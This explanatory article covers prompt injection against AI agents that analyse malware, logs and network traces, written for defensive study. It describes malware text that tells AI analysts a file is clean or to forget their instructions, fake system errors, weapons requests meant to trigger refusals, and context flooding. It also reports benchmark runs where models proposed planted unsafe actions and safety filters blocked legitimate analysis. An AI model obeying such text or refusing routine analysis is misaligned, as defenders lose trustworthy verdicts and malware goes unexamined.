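# Prompt injection through malware samples, logs and network traces read by AI analysis agents

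## How AI agents analyse untrusted files, logs and network traffic

An analysis agent is a language model that examines files, logs or network traffic by calling software tools and reading their output. Security teams use these agents to work out what a suspicious program does, or whether an alert points to a real break-in. The file or recorded activity under examination is the *sample*. The team assumes that an attacker controls the sample and therefore chose much of the text the agent reads. Some attackers now write part of that text for a model to read, such as a claim that the file is harmless or an order to stop the analysis. Such text is called *injected text*. When it reaches a model through material that someone asked the model to process, the attack is an *indirect prompt injection*.

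Much of this work happens in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's computers for intrusions. According to Hubbard's *The Augmented Analyst*, every SOC collects data, detects threats in it, triages the alerts (quickly sorting out which deserve more time), investigates the ones that matter and responds to the real ones. The data is mostly *telemetry*, meaning the logs, alerts, metrics and traces that systems record about their own activity, and there is far too much of it for people to read. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a Dropzone AI survey which found that 55% of alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert. Dropzone sells AI to address this problem, so it has an interest in the result, but few people in the field would dispute the general picture.

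Malware analysts use several tools to examine programs. A decompiler reconstructs something close to readable source code from a program's machine code. A string extractor pulls out any legible text. A sandbox is an isolated machine where an analyst can run the program and record what it does. According to the review *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026), agents that study programs without running them mostly read decompiled code, usually from Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, or its commercial rival IDA Pro.

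Developers often connect a model to such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic. A small program called a server wraps each tool and offers its functions in a standard form. The MCP documentation describes a host application that holds one client for each server and passes messages both ways. MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers by December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025).

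### One analysis from start to finish

The model relies on ordinary software to open the sample. This software assembles a block of text, the *context*, which holds standing instructions, the analyst's request and a description of each available tool. The model reads the context and writes a request to run a tool with particular settings. The software runs the tool and adds the output to the context. The model then rereads the whole context and writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until it writes a report.

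G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026) follows this loop on real files. The author, a malware analyst with 11 years in the field, built a small lab on an old laptop. One virtual machine held the AI software and the tools for examining files without running them, including Ghidra, which was connected through MCP. A second, cut off from the internet, was for running the malware. One early test used an Office document that attacked a known flaw in Microsoft's equation editor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the likely flaw and found the shellcode, the short piece of machine code that the attack runs. The analyst then asked for the web address from which the shellcode fetches the next stage. The model searched the extracted files for anything that looked like an address and found nothing, because the shellcode assembles the address only as it runs. The analyst suggested emulation, which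 means running the code in a software imitation of a computer, and that worked at once.

On a harder sample, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.1 each needed about 30 minutes to write a decryption script for a job that had taken the analyst roughly six hours by hand. (Stronger models have since replaced both.)

GPT 5.1-mini, a cheaper model, declared the Office document clean because it contained no macros, but warned of a very suspicious domain. The domain was the home page of the extraction tool, which prints its own address at the top of its output. GPT 5.1 later made the same error. Neither error involved an attack. The tool's own text and the text from the sample arrived together, and the models mistook one for the other.

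Agents analyse logs and network traffic in the same loop, but with different tools. For example, when an alert flags an odd login, the agent queries the log store, reads the results, checks which machines that account has contacted, and writes a conclusion. Each logged item is a *record*, with fixed fields such as a time and an address, and the content it carries is its *payload*. Different parties can write the fields and the payload. When a login fails, the server writes the time, but the username in the same line is whatever the visitor typed.

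The same split appears when a sandbox monitors a running program. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a study of attacks on AI-assisted reverse engineering, gives the example of a trusted tracer, a tool that logs a program's actions. The tracer may record an event accurately while the sample controls the bytes inside it, so a genuine record can contain text written by the attacker.

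### Systems in use

*Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes how VirusTotal, a service that checks files from all over the world, uses its Code Insight feature to analyse compiled programs for Apple devices. A full decompilation would often be too long for the model and too slow for a service that receives more than two million samples a day. So the pipeline first reduces each program to its entry points, key imports and exports, relevant strings and summaries of selected functions. Google's Gemini model then summarises the program from this digest in a single call. Code Insight is not strictly an agent, since the model never calls another tool, but the model still reads strings that the program's author chose.

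On October 18, 2025, the team ran all 9,981 Apple binaries that were new to VirusTotal through this pipeline. Code Insight flagged 164 as malicious, while at least one of more than 70 antivirus engines flagged 67. Manual review found that 30 of the antivirus detections were false alarms from Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft then corrected. The review also confirmed several pieces of malware that every antivirus engine had missed. Code Insight raised false alarms too. In one case, it accurately described the behaviour of a component of a legitimate decompiler but wrongly concluded that the component was malicious.

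Project Ire, a Microsoft prototype from August 2025, is much closer to a full agent. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, automated tools first identify the file's type and structure. Ghidra and another framework, angr, then map the order in which the program's parts can run. The model works through this map function by function, calling tools and summarising what it finds, and each result goes into a log that Microsoft calls a chain of evidence. A separate validator can check the draft report's claims against that log before the system produces a final report with a verdict of malicious or benign.

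On a public set of Windows drivers, Project Ire caught 83% of the malicious files, and 98% of the files it flagged were malicious. In a harder test on nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify, 89% of the files it flagged were malicious, but it found only about a quarter of the malware. Both tests measured accuracy on ordinary samples and did not test resistance to injected text.

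Analysts can build their own agent by connecting a model to Ghidra through MCP, and researchers have done so. In *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026), the agent controlled Ghidra directly and could load a program, decompile its functions, rename them according to what they seemed to do and save the new names in the project database. *Examining the Capabilities of GhidraMCP and Claude LLM for Reverse Engineering Malware* used a similar setup on ransomware, where the model also wrote notes on the code and pointed out strings of interest. Saved names and notes are convenient for the analyst, but the agent can later read its own early guesses and mistake them for established facts.

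How common this is in 2026 depends on what counts as use. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of 444 security professionals used some kind of AI or machine-learning tool at work, 36% within a defined workflow and 43% informally. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the intelligence firm Flashpoint in which 25% of security teams actively used AI agents and another 20% were running a closed pilot. In the Dropzone survey, 39% had AI in full production.

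The research firm Gartner gives a far lower estimate for stand-alone SOC agents, at 1% to 5% of their market, according to Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations*. It puts AI assistants built into existing products at 20% to 50%. Gartner also says that many features sold as "agents" are really assistants, which probably explains most of the variation between estimates. Most SOCs now use some form of AI, and perhaps a quarter or a third use something they call an agent, but independent agents that work across a company's tools are still rare.

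### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Databases had a similar problem long before language models did. Many websites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site asks for a surname and its code pastes the answer straight into a command. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, the fragment becomes part of the command and the database runs it. This is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries reliably prevent it. In a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The database parses the command before it processes the surname, so nothing in the surname can become part of the command.

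In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar fix. Engineers tend to reach for that fix when they first hear of the problem. The post gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may well comply. This resembles SQL injection, but parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by fixing the command before the database receives the values. A language model has no such stage. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything it receives, so the recruiter's request and the candidate's hidden line both feed the same prediction.

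Developers use special tags to divide a modern model's text into roles. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes one role for the user, one for the model's private reasoning and, in agents, one for tool output, which the model is supposed to treat only as information. But the tags are themselves text, and they work only as far as training has taught the model to respect them. The paper cites earlier work in which human testers, and attacks that adapt to the defence, routinely achieved success rates near 100% against models with near-perfect scores on standard injection tests. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a determined attacker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but not a hard security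 boundary.

David C accepts that marking out the data makes injection harder, as does training a model to put its instructions first, but is much more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always reword the injection. David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, so designers should plan for the remaining risk, and some jobs may be unsuitable for a language model.

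Analysis agents face a further obstacle because they have to understand the data they handle, whereas a database can store a surname without understanding it. What an agent finds in a sample should also partly determine what it does next. If the decompiled code contains a web address, for example, a good agent looks it up. A design that blocked all influence from the sample would therefore also prevent the analysis. Designers need the agent to use the content as information without following instructions in it, and that distinction is much harder to make than the one between a command and a surname.

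### The confused deputy

David C suggests the older idea of the *confused deputy* as a better guide. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. In the original example, the deputy was a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code. It had permission to write in the directory where the system kept its billing records. Users did not, but they could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. A user gave the billing file as the destination, and the compiler overwrote it.

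An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed. The compiler, for example, would not have been tricked if it had opened the output file with the user's permissions instead of its own. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no fix of this kind works inside the model. Designers can still limit the damage. The post's rule of thumb is to assume that injected text might get the agent to do anything an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. The post also includes a principle from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's information should have no more privileges than that party has.

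With malware, that party is the malware's author. Taken literally, the principle would let an agent reading a live sample search the file and decompile its functions, since the author gains nothing from either. It would not let the agent close an alert or change a firewall. Some teams already let agents do more than this. Palmer reports that in the Flashpoint survey, the tasks agents took part in included blocking IP addresses and updating blacklists.

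Removing an agent's dangerous tools does not stop an attacker from manipulating it into calling a malicious file harmless, and its verdict is still trusted. Dropzone AI describes the worst failure of a SOC agent as an investigation that concludes a real threat is benign.

### When the material is hostile and the text is evidence

Most writing on indirect prompt injection is about office assistants that read email or summarise web pages. Nearly all of that material is innocent, and an assistant can usually discard a message containing a strange command without losing much. A malware analysis agent, however, is often given malicious files, and it can't discard the suspicious ones because its job is to examine them.

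The agent reads the sample because someone already suspects it. In Santos-Grueiro's threat model, the attacker controls the program and can shape whatever Ghidra and similar tools report about it, but does not control the tools, the analyst's instructions, the company that supplies the model or the rules that govern the agent. The agent can therefore read the attacker's message even when every tool works perfectly, because the tools extract it accurately. A sandbox doesn't prevent this either. It keeps the malware's code away from other machines, but its purpose is to send the analyst a description of what happened, and that description includes the malware's text.

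Deleting suspicious text is a poor defence because the analyst needs to see it. Malware is full of wording that looks like instructions, such as shell commands, ransom notes and messages to its operators, so a filter that removed everything imperative would remove much of the evidence. A passage addressed to an AI analyst is also telling evidence, since honest software has little reason to contain one. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports that the security group Cisco Talos hunts for such passages and has collected 84 samples from four malware families that contain them. Fetterman also points out that these passages must be in plain language for a model to act on them, which makes them detectable, and advises building the tools so that text inside a sample counts "as evidence, never as instruction".

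It is hard to check whether a model has followed that rule, because its verdicts are unreliable even without injected text. The G DATA analyst added up to five verification passes, still found frequent mistakes in key parts of the reports, and concluded that models could not yet be trusted with verdicts. Microsoft notes that there is no automatic way to check whether a malware classification is correct, only expert review. If an agent wrongly clears a file that contains injected text, the text may have caused the error, or the agent may have made the same error without it. To find out which, an analyst needs a matching file without the text, and seldom has one for a real sample.

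## How text in a sample comes to be treated as an instruction or as proof

An agent can reach a false conclusion even when every tool in the analysis works correctly. For example, a string extractor may copy a sentence out of a program accurately, but the agent goes wrong if it then obeys the sentence or cites it as proof of what the program does. Santos-Grueiro calls this step *promotion*, meaning that content from the sample gains a role, such as instruction or proof, without the authority or support that the role requires.

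Further evidence can justify giving content a stronger role. An agent may find a web address in a sample's strings, then find the code that uses it, and finally see the program contact it in a sandbox. The agent can then report the address as a confirmed finding. Calling it confirmed after reading only the strings would have been promotion, even if the guess later proved right.

### One network event, five properties

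Santos-Grueiro distinguishes five properties of a record, using the example of a network event in a trusted tracer's log. A common Linux tracer, strace, runs a program and records its system calls, the requests the program makes to the operating system. Each line of the log gives the call's name, arguments and return value, according to the tool's manual page, *strace(1)*.

Suppose a sample connects to an outside server and sends a message that the program is a harmless configuration tool and nobody needs to check its network activity. When the tracer logs the call, it records the attacker's message among the arguments.

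| Property | What it asks | Answer for the traced event |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction integrity | Did the tool record the observation correctly? | Yes, the call happened as logged |
| Record origin | Which trusted tool created the record? | The tracer |
| Payload origin | Who controls the content that the record carries? | The sample's author |
| Instruction privilege | May that content direct an action? | No |
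| Evidential weight | Which claims can the record support? | That the program sent these bytes to this address during this run |

A single label of "trusted" or "untrusted" does not fit this record, because the line contains both good evidence of what the program did and a message from the attacker. If the agent trusts the whole line because a reliable tool wrote it, it also trusts the attacker's message. Distrusting the whole line discards the evidence.

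How much a log proves depends on the claim. For example, a log may record a sample trying to send a server a message that describes the program as harmless. The sample's author chose both the destination and the message, but the log is still good evidence that the program tried to reach that destination. If the call returned an error, the log is evidence of an attempted connection, not a completed one. The log doesn't show who runs the server, and the message is no evidence that the program is harmless. The log is good evidence that the program tried to send such a message, which is itself suspicious.

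An instruction's authority depends on who gives it. If the analyst told the agent to skip the network checks, the agent could reasonably do so. The same words in a message captured in a network trace have no such authority, so they cannot change the agent's rules or authorise the use of a tool. The agent may still look up a destination because it appears in the trace, if its standing instructions allow the lookup.

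By default, strace prints only the first 32 bytes of any string, which leaves little room for an injected instruction. An analyst has to raise that limit to see everything the malware sent, but this also gives the attacker more room.

### Text obeyed as an instruction

Santos-Grueiro describes three ways promotion happens. In the most familiar, called *authority confusion*, the agent treats words from the sample as if they came from the analyst or from the system's own rules. In the traced event, this happens if the agent drops its network checks because of the message. It can safely quote the message in its report as long as it still runs the checks.

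Text in a sample can influence an agent without looking like a command. A function name or log field can suggest that the sample belongs to a particular malware family, and the agent may rearrange its work around that suggestion. Santos-Grueiro counts a failure only when the output goes beyond mentioning the text and shows that the agent gave it authority. For example, the agent's plan might follow directions found in the sample, or its report might cite the sample's text as a policy.

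A model may take tool output for an order even when the tags around it mark it as tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* argues that this happens because models judge who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds. The paper tests this with *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model has assigned to a piece of text. The probes were trained on identical passages inside different tags, so they could learn only the effect of the tags.

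The researchers then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. Across four models, the probes still gave this text an average probability of 76% to 88% of being the user's and at most 20% of being tool output. If tags governed how the models distinguished user text from tool output, the probes should have classed nearly all of it as tool output.

This internal confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a secret file while it summarised a web page, the success rate rose from 2% when the injected request registered least like a user's message to 70% when it registered most like one.

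A model can also mistake injected text for its own reasoning. In a similar file-leaking test, ordinary injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model. When the web page also contained text that imitated the model's private reasoning, success rose to 56–70%. In a related chat test, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models were not evaluating the argument. The probe experiments covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and none of these tests involved malware. But an analysis agent receives decompiled code and logs through the same tool channel, so it probably has the same weakness.

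### Text accepted as proof

An attacker can also mislead an agent without telling it to do anything. Santos-Grueiro calls this *evidence confusion*. For example, a harmless program might contain the name of a password-stealing feature but no code that could steal a password. The string extractor lists the name, the decompiler shows a line of code that stores it, and a third tool copies it into a field for possible capabilities. All three records come from the same few bytes of the program, but they seem to agree, so the agent may report that the program steals passwords.

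Intelligence analysts call this problem circular reporting, in which a single source reaches them through several channels and looks like independent confirmation. The mistake is easy to make in reverse engineering, where good practice is to examine a program with several tools. Doing so usually improves the analysis, but it also gives each planted string more chances to appear in the tools' output.

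Besides counting one source three times, the agent errs by treating a name as proof that a program can do what the name describes. Santos-Grueiro therefore distinguishes a record's origin from what it can prove. Text present in the file supports only the observation that it is there. If working code refers to the text or can reach it, that may support a hypothesis. To validate a claim, the agent needs structural or behavioural evidence that fits it, such as a usable path through the code that performs the theft. The traced event validates the claim that the program sent data, because it records that behaviour. It would validate a claim that the data contained passwords only if the bytes showed them.

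Evidence confusion is harder to detect than an injected instruction. A filter that searches for commands addressed to a model would not flag the name of a feature. The model may also misjudge the evidence while still doing what the analyst asked.

### An unconfirmed note reused as confirmed

Agents often save notes for later. Suppose an agent examines a harmless program, finds a suggestive string and notes that the program might allow remote control. Another agent later retrieves the note while preparing a report. If the software saved the note without marking the claim as unconfirmed, the report may describe remote control as confirmed, although nobody has found new evidence. Santos-Grueiro calls this *tainted-state promotion*. Taint is a label that marks data as derived from an untrusted source, and in this example the note has lost either that label or the doubt that went with it.

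When an agent summarises an attacker's claim, the claim appears in the agent's words and under its name, which makes its origin harder to see. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of false entries planted in agents' memories, discusses earlier work that found an attacker can disguise an untrusted origin through the agent's own summaries, a trusted tool that repeats the text, or manufactured agreement. That work concluded that software has to record an entry's origin when it writes the entry.

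An accurate record of where a statement came from does not show whether it is true. In one of the study's test collections, 18.7% of the entries were harmless but came from untrusted sources, while 1.18% were planted falsehoods. A rule that rejected everything untrusted would have thrown out about sixteen harmless entries for each false one. Malware analysis is a more extreme case, because almost everything an agent learns about a sample comes from the sample itself. The origin label gives the agent a reason to be careful, but the agent needs new evidence to decide which notes to believe.

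Handing work from one agent to another may create a similar problem. Santos-Grueiro cites experiments by Chang and colleagues with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that tested whether injected text could get code executed. The attacks succeeded 2% to 4% of the time against single agents and 72% to 80% of the time in Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents. Chang and colleagues attribute the increase to retrieval, delegation and each agent seeing only part of the context. Their attacks did not target saved notes.

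### Making the model stop or refuse

Some attackers try to stop the agent from completing its analysis. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware containing fabricated system messages meant to make an agent abort, cut short or refuse its analysis. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports on malicious code that opens with a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons. Researchers at the security company Socket think the request is there to trigger a safety refusal.

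*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, separates attacks that tell an agent to abandon the user's task from those that leave the task in place. Stopping an analysis clearly abandons the task. It is not one of Santos-Grueiro's three failures, and a refusal can happen without any promotion. The model may correctly attribute the dangerous request to the sample, treat none of it as true, and still refuse to continue because the subject triggers its safety training, which leaves the malware unexamined.

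Fabricated system messages are harder to classify. They seem to work only if the model treats them as coming from its own software, which would be authority confusion with an unusual goal. The distinction between authority confusion and other attacks matters for measurement, because a test that counts only the cases where a model treats sample text as an instruction or as proof can give a good score to a model that an attacker can easily stop.

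### How RARE-Bench tests for promotion

Real malware seldom comes with a matching file that lacks the injected text, so Santos-Grueiro built RARE-Bench to provide such files. The benchmark consists of small C programs for Linux, such as configuration parsers and encoding routines. Some include inert imitations of security features, but none steals data or does any damage.

Each program has a clean version, from which the others are made. An adversarial version changes a string, function name, log-like field or other content to induce one particular promotion, such as a model treating the text as an instruction or as proof. A control version adds harmless content of a similar kind. If the controls misled models as often as the adversarial versions did, the likely cause would be clutter or a longer prompt, not the attack.

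Adversarial versions and their controls must pass the same behaviour checks as the clean program. These checks run the program on fixed inputs and compare its output, exit status and declared side effects. Separate positive controls contain real evidence for a claim, so the tests can detect a defence that rejects true findings along with false ones.

The programs are well matched, but the checks cover only selected behaviour and do not prove that two versions are equivalent in every respect. Recompiling also changes much more than the planted text, and the altered files differ from their clean partners by between 2,908 and 6,712 bytes. The comparison therefore covers all the input the model receives from each version, so no result can be traced to a single phrase.

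Fixed code scores the answers, rather than another language model. It checks for the specific false conclusion or action that each adversarial version is designed to produce. A model does not fail for quoting the planted text, rejecting it or treating it as an open question. If the model's position is unclear, the scorer marks the answer as unresolved rather than safe. A human reader checked 120 answers without seeing the scorer's results and agreed with the scorer wherever both reached a decision. On whether the model had affirmed the planted content, both reached a decision for only 65 answers.

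Santos-Grueiro ran three studies on different sets of programs:

| Study | Programs | Models | Calls | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad exploratory study | 30 | 4 | 11,520 | Compare four ways of presenting samples to models |
| Controlled holdout | 20 | 2 | 528 | Repeat the attack on new programs and test individual defences |
| Instrumented workflow | 16 | 2 | 688 | Test the defences on output from real analysis tools |

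The broad study used 30 programs in a total of 120 versions. It tested each version twice with every combination of four models, four presentations and three tasks, for 11,520 calls. Answers about the same program tend to resemble each other, so the effective sample is closer to 30 than to 11,520, and Santos-Grueiro treats the program as the independent unit in the statistics.

### A strong effect in one study and a weak one in another

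The controlled holdout produced the clearest result. Santos-Grueiro mixed the sample's text into the model's context with no special marking, and planted a request for an unsafe action. The models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, proposed that action in 35 of 40 adversarial cases and in none of the 40 clean ones, a difference of 87.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 75 to 97.5). Nothing ran the proposed actions. Santos-Grueiro had fixed the programs, targets and analysis before collecting any answers, which left little room to pick a flattering result afterwards. Marking the sample's text as data reduced the count from 35 to 15, and fixed code outside the model then blocked all 15.

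The broad study found a much smaller effect. Its plainest presentation also mixed the sample's text into the context without protection, but the adversarial versions raised the rate of promotion by only 3.89 percentage points (95% interval −0.78 to 9.56). This interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. The intervals for the other three presentations, each of which added some protection, also include zero.

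The raw counts show why the estimate is so uncertain. In the plainest presentation, the scorer could compare 437 pairs of clean and adversarial answers. The model made the planted mistake only on the adversarial version in 30 pairs, only on the clean version in 13, and on both in five. Models sometimes reach the attacker's preferred conclusion without an attack, and without the clean versions for comparison, those errors would have looked like successful attacks.

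The broad study also had a weaker design. Santos-Grueiro listed the exact targets after collecting the answers, and calls the results exploratory for that reason. Across all four presentations, the scorer could resolve only 1,778 of 5,760 pairs (about 31%), and the rest might have behaved differently.

Harmless clutter also reduced task completion. In the plainest presentation, the models completed their tasks in 91.9% of clean cases, 86.2% of adversarial cases and 79.4% of control cases, where the added text was harmless. When an agent does worse on a file full of strange text, the extra material alone may therefore be the cause.

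The difference between 87.5 and 3.89 points probably comes from what each study planted. The holdout's figure is for one kind of attack, a request for an unsafe action. The broad study's figure is an average over all three kinds of promotion, many types of content and two additional models. If so, some injected text works very well and most hardly works, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

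Even a request for an unsafe action does not always succeed. The workflow study used the same two models with Ghidra, angr and r2pipe, a programming interface to the reverse-engineering tool radare2. The planted text reached the model in all 32 adversarial sessions that tested tool use, but neither model proposed the unsafe action. Those sessions presented the sample's content as structured records and restricted the agent to a fixed list of tools, which may have helped block the attack. The holdout's 35 out of 40 is best read as proof that such an attack can work on recent models, not as an estimate of how often it will.

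The workflow study found evidence for only one of the other two failures. False claims gained enough apparent support to pass a basic check in all 32 drafts that combined the three tools' records of planted content, but in none of the 48 drafts that used one tool alone. The study found no example of an old guess returning as a fact, although the danger is plausible. In its test of saved notes, no model tried to upgrade an unconfirmed note without new evidence.

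All of these programs are synthetic, and real malware is usually larger, messier and deliberately hard to read. The tasks were also short. The agent in the workflow study's tool test had two turns, while a real investigation can involve dozens of tool calls and notes that last for months. Santos-Grueiro did not test open-ended agents, unrestricted tools or long-term memory. Only the broad study used more than two models.

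## Injected text found in real malware

Since 2025, security companies have regularly reported malware samples containing text addressed to AI analysts. Some malware authors try to make the model call the file clean. Others try to make it treat its session as crashed, refuse the job on safety grounds, or use up its context window before it reaches the malicious code.

The purpose of injected text is usually clear from reading it. Showing whether it works requires testing it on a model, and few published reports include such a test. None of the reports names a security product that let a malicious file through because of the text inside it.

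### Asking for a clean verdict

Fetterman traces the practice to FRUITSHELL, a short 2025 script written in PowerShell, a command language for Windows. FRUITSHELL is a reverse shell, which connects the victim's computer to the attacker's so that the attacker can type commands on the victim's. It opens with a two-line comment for AI models, in which its author claims that the script only does harmless arithmetic and that nobody needs to analyse it. The script contains no such arithmetic. PowerShell skips comments, so this one doesn't affect the attack itself.

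Google's threat intelligence team reported that FRUITSHELL was in active use, but public accounts do not link it to a particular group. Assured (2025), summarising Google's findings, describes it as publicly available, so anyone could be using it.

Other attackers have copied the comment. In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first reached VirusTotal, Fetterman found the same two lines, word for word, in nine more scripts from at least four actors. None of the nine is a variant of FRUITSHELL, and they range from simple scripts to an advanced collection that Talos tracks as ROZESHELL. The copying shows that the comment is easy to add. It is weaker evidence that the comment works, because attackers rarely learn why a file got past a scanner and may be copying the comment in the hope that it helps.

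Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes another early case, a Windows program that its author seems to have named Skynet. Someone in the Netherlands uploaded it anonymously to VirusTotal in early June 2025, and nobody knows who wrote it or why. The program looks half finished; for example, it prints the data it collects to the screen instead of sending it anywhere. The author included a passage telling an AI model to forget its instructions, take up an unrelated job and reply that it had found no malware.

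Check Point had OpenAI's o3 examine the code through IDA Pro, after making sure that the model could do no damage. The model ignored the injected text and continued its analysis, as did GPT-4.1. Check Point thought the text was poorly worded and that a working attack would need much more skill. Both models are now old, and their resistance to one clumsy injection is weak evidence of how a current model would handle a better one.

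A third case comes from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. Koi Security found a malicious package posing as an add-on for ESLint, a tool that checks code for mistakes. Its author had included an unused variable containing a sentence that vouched for the code. Koi's detection engine flagged the package because of that sentence. According to The Hacker News (2025), a user first uploaded the package in February 2024, and by December 2025 it had 18,988 downloads and was still available. Those downloads don't show that the sentence fooled any scanner, and the author may have added the sentence in a later version.

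### Pretending that the session has failed

In June 2026, SentinelLABS described a much more elaborate attempt in macOS.Gaslight, a backdoor that gives an attacker remote control of a Mac. It can also steal browser data, command histories and the file where macOS keeps saved passwords. The program contains 38 fake system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes in total, formatted to resemble the text that an agent's own software produces.

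The messages describe expired access tokens, exhausted memory, a full disk and operations that keep failing. Some are false warnings about injection vulnerabilities. If the agent gave up, a busy team could blame a technical fault, so the malware's author did not need to argue that the file was harmless.

SentinelLABS has high confidence that the program belongs to a group of macOS attacks aligned with North Korea. The main evidence is that the file matches an Apple detection rule from a family SentinelLABS associates with North Korean activity. The malware's author did little to resist conventional analysis but made the program remove its Telegram access token from its own error messages, evidently expecting that an investigator would read them.

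SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and does not report testing the messages on a model. The report is good evidence of what the malware's author wanted, but it does not show whether a current agent would believe 38 error messages found inside a suspicious file.

### Provoking a refusal

Many AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and also add a separate safety filter that can block an answer. Some malware authors now try to trigger a refusal or the filter.

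In June 2026, attackers used packages on PyPI, Python's package registry, to hide code that steals passwords and access keys. SC Media reports that Socket found 37 malicious files across 19 packages in this campaign, known as Hades. Many of the packages were for bioinformatics. The malicious code is in a JavaScript file that opens with a block of plain text for AI models.

Accounts of that text differ. Socket's researchers read it as a weapons request meant to make the model refuse. StepSecurity (2026) describes instructions for the model to ignore the code below them, classify the package as clean and write a favourable report. Both accounts may be right, since ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports that Socket found fake system instructions as well as the weapons request. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) lists two versions of the JavaScript file, so the text may also have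 differed between them.

Zscaler found an instruction in the Hades file to give a false clean verdict. Its report marks the verdict itself as "observed" but does not name a scanner that complied.

Attribution is also uncertain. StepSecurity treats Hades as the latest work of an attacker it calls Miasma. Zscaler has high confidence that a group called TeamPCP was behind the earlier attacks in the same family, known as Shai-Hulud. But on May 12, 2026, TeamPCP published the source code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and reportedly announced a $1,000 prize for the largest attack built from it. Similar code is therefore no longer good evidence that the same group is responsible.

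The clearest test of this kind of text used a related sample from npm. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, describes a Shai-Hulud file that opens with what look like classified documents about weapons. Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them:

| Model | How Cohen used it | Result |
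|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every mode tested, including the chatbot and the Claude Code agent | Safety filter blocked the answer |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Found the malware |
| Gemini | API (direct access for software) | Safety filter blocked the answer |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Various | Read the whole file and reported both the malicious code and the injected text |

Cohen watched the blocked models' answers appear and saw that they identified the disguised code, and even the planted text, before the filter replaced them with a refusal. This fits Gemini's results, where the chatbot completed the task but the API did not.

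Cohen's test was small, but it shows that text from real malware can stop widely used AI products from delivering an analysis. Cohen reports outcomes without the number of runs, and warns that the outcomes will change as companies adjust their filters. The test covered only general-purpose models, not commercial malware scanners built on them.

By September 2026, the same idea had appeared in an attack connected to the war in Ukraine. ESET found a request for help with building a nuclear weapon in a comment in a VBScript file, a type of Windows script, that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to download and install MATCHBOIL, a malware downloader that only this group uses. ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker. In other recent attacks, the group's malware also checked whether analysis tools such as IDA were running, so the group probably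 saw AI scanners as one more tool to evade.

BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that no public report identifies a model or security product that GuardBreaker bypassed. Cohen's results make it plausible that a similar comment would stop some models, but Cohen tested a different file with different text.

### Filling the context window

ESET describes an npm package, discovered by Socket, whose main file repeats a stock phrase of chatbot flattery tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. The package's author apparently hoped to fill the model's *context window*, the limited amount of text it can process at once, so that it would never examine the script.

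The package's author also tried other methods. Socket's summary of the discovery, which appears on its page for an unrelated package, *cy-npm-test*, lists injected instructions, comments meant to trigger safety rules, and disguised code. Socket says the package "tests" AI malware scanners, but that doesn't make clear whether the author was running an experiment or preparing an attack. Neither ESET's account nor Socket's summary identifies the author or any scanner that failed.

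Unlike the other methods, flooding does not depend on the model accepting a false claim or following an instruction. It can work even on a model that is good at ignoring instructions in a file, if the software around the model passes along the repeated text and drops what follows. This is partly an ordinary software problem, because a program that prepares files for the model can measure their length and collapse repeated lines without interpreting them.

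### How often the text works

Talos found its 84 samples with CAIRN, a toolkit for hunting, classifying and tracking malware that involves AI (Fetterman, *Introducing CAIRN*, 2026). The samples date from January 2025 to July 2026, and the four families are FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE.

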